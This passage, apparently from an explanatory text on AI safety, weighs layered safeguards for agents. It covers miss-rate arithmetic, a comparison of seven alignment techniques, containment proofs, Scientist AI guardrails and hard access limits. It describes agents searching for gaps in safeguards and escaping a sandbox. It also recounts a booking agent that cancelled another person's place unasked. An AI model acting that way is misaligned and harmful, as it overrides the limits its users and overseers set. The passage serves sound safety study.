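If q is 1 in 10,000, this probability is 63% for 10,000 candidates and 95% for 30,000. With a fifth layer like the others, the agent would have to consider about ten times as many candidates for the same chance, which might not take a fast agent long.

The agent's chances are much worse if it has to test its ideas on the real safeguards. It would fail 9,999 times on average before succeeding, so if the shop stopped it after three refusals, its chance of success would be only about 3 in 10,000. The shop should therefore keep copies of its rules and model judges away from the agent, so it cannot practise on them.

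A more capable agent could also raise every layer's miss rate, because it may be better at persuading a reviewer, recognising a test and finding faults in a sandbox. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is already harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If each layer's miss rate rose from 10% to 30%, the chance that all four layers miss would rise 81-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 120, even if the layers stayed independent.

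An agent can search in this way without malice. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) describe an Australian who asked his personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other people's places, and it cancelled the place of the person at the front of the queue. He had not asked for this and told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't.

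### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Two layers help little if the conditions that defeat one also defeat the other. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for such conditions in seven alignment techniques, which are ways of training or designing a model to behave as intended:

- **Human feedback:** people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.
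- **AI feedback:** another model gives the ratings, following principles that people have written.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides of a question, a person picks the winner, and training rewards it.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them.
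- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, trains a stronger system on the result, and repeats the process.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

They then asked whether each technique might fail under seven conditions. One is a high "safety tax", meaning that the technique is more expensive, or reduces performance more, than developers are willing or able to accept. Others are extreme or sudden gains in capability, models that learn early in training to fake good behaviour, and AI systems that collude. Another is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. The last two are that checking an answer is not much easier than producing it, and that good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

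In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai judged the technique vulnerable to the condition.

| Technique | High cost | Capability gains | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Difficult checking | Poor generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
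| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |

The three techniques that are easiest to adopt overlap the most. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and human feedback differs only on collusion. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a large body of text, and rely on somebody being able to judge its answers. A developer who combined them would therefore gain less protection than from three techniques that overlapped less.

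Dung and Mai favour three lines of research. The first is work on Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which have few weaknesses besides their cost. Public funding could pay for this work, which companies in a race might avoid. They consider Scientist AI more practical because it doesn't need people to divide up every task. The second is combining debate with representation engineering, since poor generalisation is the only condition both are vulnerable to. The third is studying how training generalises, because six of the seven techniques depend on it.

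The analysis is theoretical and is presented as exploratory and highly uncertain. Some of its judgements are close calls. For example, the discussion describes iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. Two techniques with a "yes" in the same column might also fail on different models, so the table can't provide a joint miss rate like the one Yang measured for safeguards that check actions. The cost column also differs from the others, because adding a cheap technique doesn't make an expensive one cheaper.

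The study also leaves out monitoring and limits on access. All seven techniques belong to the first level of the shop's defences, the training and design of the model. Dung and Mai consider the omitted measures promising additions because they work so differently from these techniques.

### Security mindset and ordinary paranoia

Yudkowsky's dialogue also criticises adding safeguards one at a time. Programmers with what he calls "ordinary paranoia" imagine attacks and block each one. Those with a "security mindset" ask which assumptions the system's safety depends on, and try to design the system so that it doesn't need them.

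His example is a file of passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else on the computer. The programmer can then encrypt that key and hide another, and so on up to seven keys. But an attacker who has found the first two has probably discovered a way to read the whole disk, and so will get the other five.

The better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file gets only the hashes.

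MIRI's dialogue allows for redundancy. Its security expert would still restrict access to the file, in case somebody finds a way to break the hash. The dialogue objects to stacking weak defences without a strong one, such as applying twenty amateur codes in sequence, which a professional could break in an afternoon.

Yudkowsky applies this to AI as well. He thinks that if an AI system is looking for something that would hurt people, its designers have already made a mistake, even if they have built clever barriers to stop it. In his view, they should build a system that never runs such a search. He would also require the system to wait for approval before it uses any new ability, so that nobody has to notice a problem and stop it in time.

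Nobody has the equivalent of a hash for current models. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe that a well-designed hash is hard to reverse, but engineers have no comparable theory of how a trained model chooses its actions. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the same expert warns that building something very new is a serious undertaking because its builders have to invent their own best practices. A company that insisted on a sound argument that the model itself is safe would have to stop using capable agents, and a company that uses them anyway is better off with imperfect layers than with none.

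The criticism is still useful because a sound argument can often be made for part of a system. The shop's owner can show that the coding assistant has no key to the customer database, even though they can't show that it is honest. The criticism applies most strongly to an owner who gives the assistant the key and then adds five monitors to watch how it's used.

### Is containment mathematically impossible?

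Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that nobody can guarantee the total containment of a machine far more intelligent than people. Their proof uses the halting problem. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof has four steps:

1. Assume that a perfect checker exists, which can decide whether any program, given any input, will harm people.
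2. Take any program T and any input. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and otherwise does not.
4. The checker could therefore decide whether T stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied within weeks. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the result concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers only have to check particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, for example, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Engineers have also proved important properties of programs written with such proofs in mind. This is less reassuring for today's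 models, because developers train them and do not design them to be easy to check. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may remain unpredictable in practice.

The proof also counts a control as containing a machine only if it stops every harmful run and allows all the others. A sandbox doesn't have to be that exact, because it can stop harmless actions too. The shop's egress control only has to check whether a request's destination is on its list. It can do this whatever program produced the request, without predicting what the assistant will do next. The proof also relies on isolation, since it assumes that T can't harm anyone while it is cut off from the outside world.

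Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checkers are possible, with an error rate that may be very small but never zero. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no verifier can be infallible, complete and tractable at once, which roughly means never wrong, able to settle every case, and fast enough to use. Safety engineers can give up completeness by rejecting any system the verifier can't settle, but they would then reject some safe systems too.

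*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems only from operations already proved safe, with a guarantee that every run ends. Nobody has yet built anything as useful as a modern language model this way.

### Four ways to prepare for stronger agents

People who accept that current layers are imperfect can still disagree about what developers should do next.

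| Position | What its supporters would have to show |
|---|---|
| Layers can provide lasting protection | Safeguards will improve at least as fast as agents' ability to find gaps in them |
| Layers can gain time for better verification | Researchers will learn to verify agents before the layers stop working |
| Development should slow down until the evidence improves | Competitors will slow down too, and the extra time will produce better evidence |
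| Developers should build systems that are not agents | These systems will have no hidden goals, will be useful enough to compete, and will stay safe when people connect them to tools |

It is hard to establish that layers will keep working as agents improve, because nobody can test them against an agent that doesn't exist yet. Skilled human attackers can test them instead, but their failure shows only that the layers resist attackers like them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that a group of agents could already escape a professionally run environment. A company can still use layers now without claiming that they will always work.

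A more modest aim is for the layers to hold until good verification is available, which would be easier if development slowed. If the layers would remain adequate for L years at the current pace and good verification is V years away, development would have to slow to L/V of its current pace. For illustration, if L were two and V were five, that would be 40%. This assumes that verification research doesn't slow down too, which it might, since researchers need access to the newest models to study them.

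Slowing down can be justified without knowing that a disaster is likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) invokes the precautionary principle, under which people should assess a risk before taking it if the harm could be extreme and its likelihood is unknown. Governments and scientists have applied this principle to research that could make viruses more dangerous. The paper also cites surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from superintelligent AI above 10%. These opinions make the risk hard to dismiss, though they are not measurements. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that developers should proceed more cautiously if their safety techniques tend to fail together.

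Delay also has drawbacks, such as postponing medical and scientific benefits. A developer that slows down alone may lose business to less careful competitors, as in the prisoner's dilemma over dropping a safeguard. Supporters of a slower pace therefore need a way to check that others comply, and they need to say clearly what evidence would justify speeding up again.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is an attempt to build a system that doesn't search for ways to reach a goal. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a research tool and as a guardrail that checks other agents' actions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central component, a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true.

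The Predictor differs from an ordinary language model in two main ways. First, its training data separates facts from claims. If a company says its product is safe, the data records that the company said so, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe. A model that learns to continue human text may also learn to imitate the goals of the people who wrote it. Second, developers never reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people use its predictions, so training gives it no reason to mislead anyone.

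As a guardrail, the Predictor estimates the chance of a specified harm if an action goes ahead (p₁) and if it doesn't (p₀). The guardrail compares the two on a logarithmic scale:

Δ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)).

It blocks the action if Δ reaches a threshold that people have chosen. Suppose uploading the shop's error log would raise the chance of a privacy breach from 0.1% to 2%. The odds of a breach would then be about 20 times higher, which gives a Δ of about 3. A threshold of 0.7, which corresponds roughly to a doubling of the odds, would block the upload.

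The main safety result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The Predictors that training could begin with are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, and R is the highest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

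Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many wrong predictions that fit together, and that C is small because nothing in the training searches for such a combination. This resembles the original case for layers, which is that faults in different layers rarely coincide unless something searches for faults that do.

These are only arguments, since nobody has measured C or R for a real system. The 2026 paper sets out what preparing the training data must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method, and it acknowledges that its training requirements are hard to check from outside. Its guarantee doesn't cover misuse, prompt injection, honest mistakes or agents that people build around the Predictor.

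The shop would need an agent built around the Predictor, because something has to plan and make the changes to the checkout page. Lu and Bengio therefore present Scientist AI as one layer among several, alongside limits on permissions, independent checks and monitoring. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would make companies reluctant to rely on it. They also doubt that a very capable system would necessarily remain free of goals.

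### Limits that do not depend on outwitting the agent

Some safeguards work even if nobody can predict or recognise what the agent is trying to do. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an agent making a trillion guesses a second would need about five billion billion years, on average, to find the right one. More intelligence would hardly help the agent guess the key, although it might help the agent find a copy of the key or a way around it.

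| Limit | What it prevents | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No database key anywhere the assistant can reach | Reading or changing customer records through the database's normal login | Help with faults that appear only in real customer data |
| No network connection | Sending data out or attacking other systems directly | Web searches, software downloads and contact with the payment provider |
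| Refunds of no more than $500 a day, enforced by the payment system | Larger losses through refunds, whatever the reason for them | Quick handling of larger refunds, which have to wait for a person |

Bengio and colleagues suggest related limits on the agent itself, such as narrow knowledge and a short planning horizon. An agent that can plan only a few steps ahead would struggle to carry out a complicated attack, but it would also struggle with legitimate work such as redesigning the shop's website.

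Another option is to restrict what an agent can say. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal to let a contained system answer only yes or no. Ten such answers allow 1,024 possible messages, few enough for someone to consider where each might lead, while a kilobyte of text allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰. But this restriction would prevent a coding assistant from writing code.

These limits still depend on the software that enforces them and on the people who can change them. An employee might give the assistant the key because it asked persuasively, or leave a copy online, as some of Hugging Face's users had done before the July attack. The shop can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve any new access.

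Keeping the limits also means giving up more as agents improve. The shop loses very little by keeping customer records from an assistant that can only fix web pages. If a later assistant could use those records to double the shop's sales, the owner would be under much more pressure to give it access, and monitors and reviewers might by then be less able to catch its mistakes.
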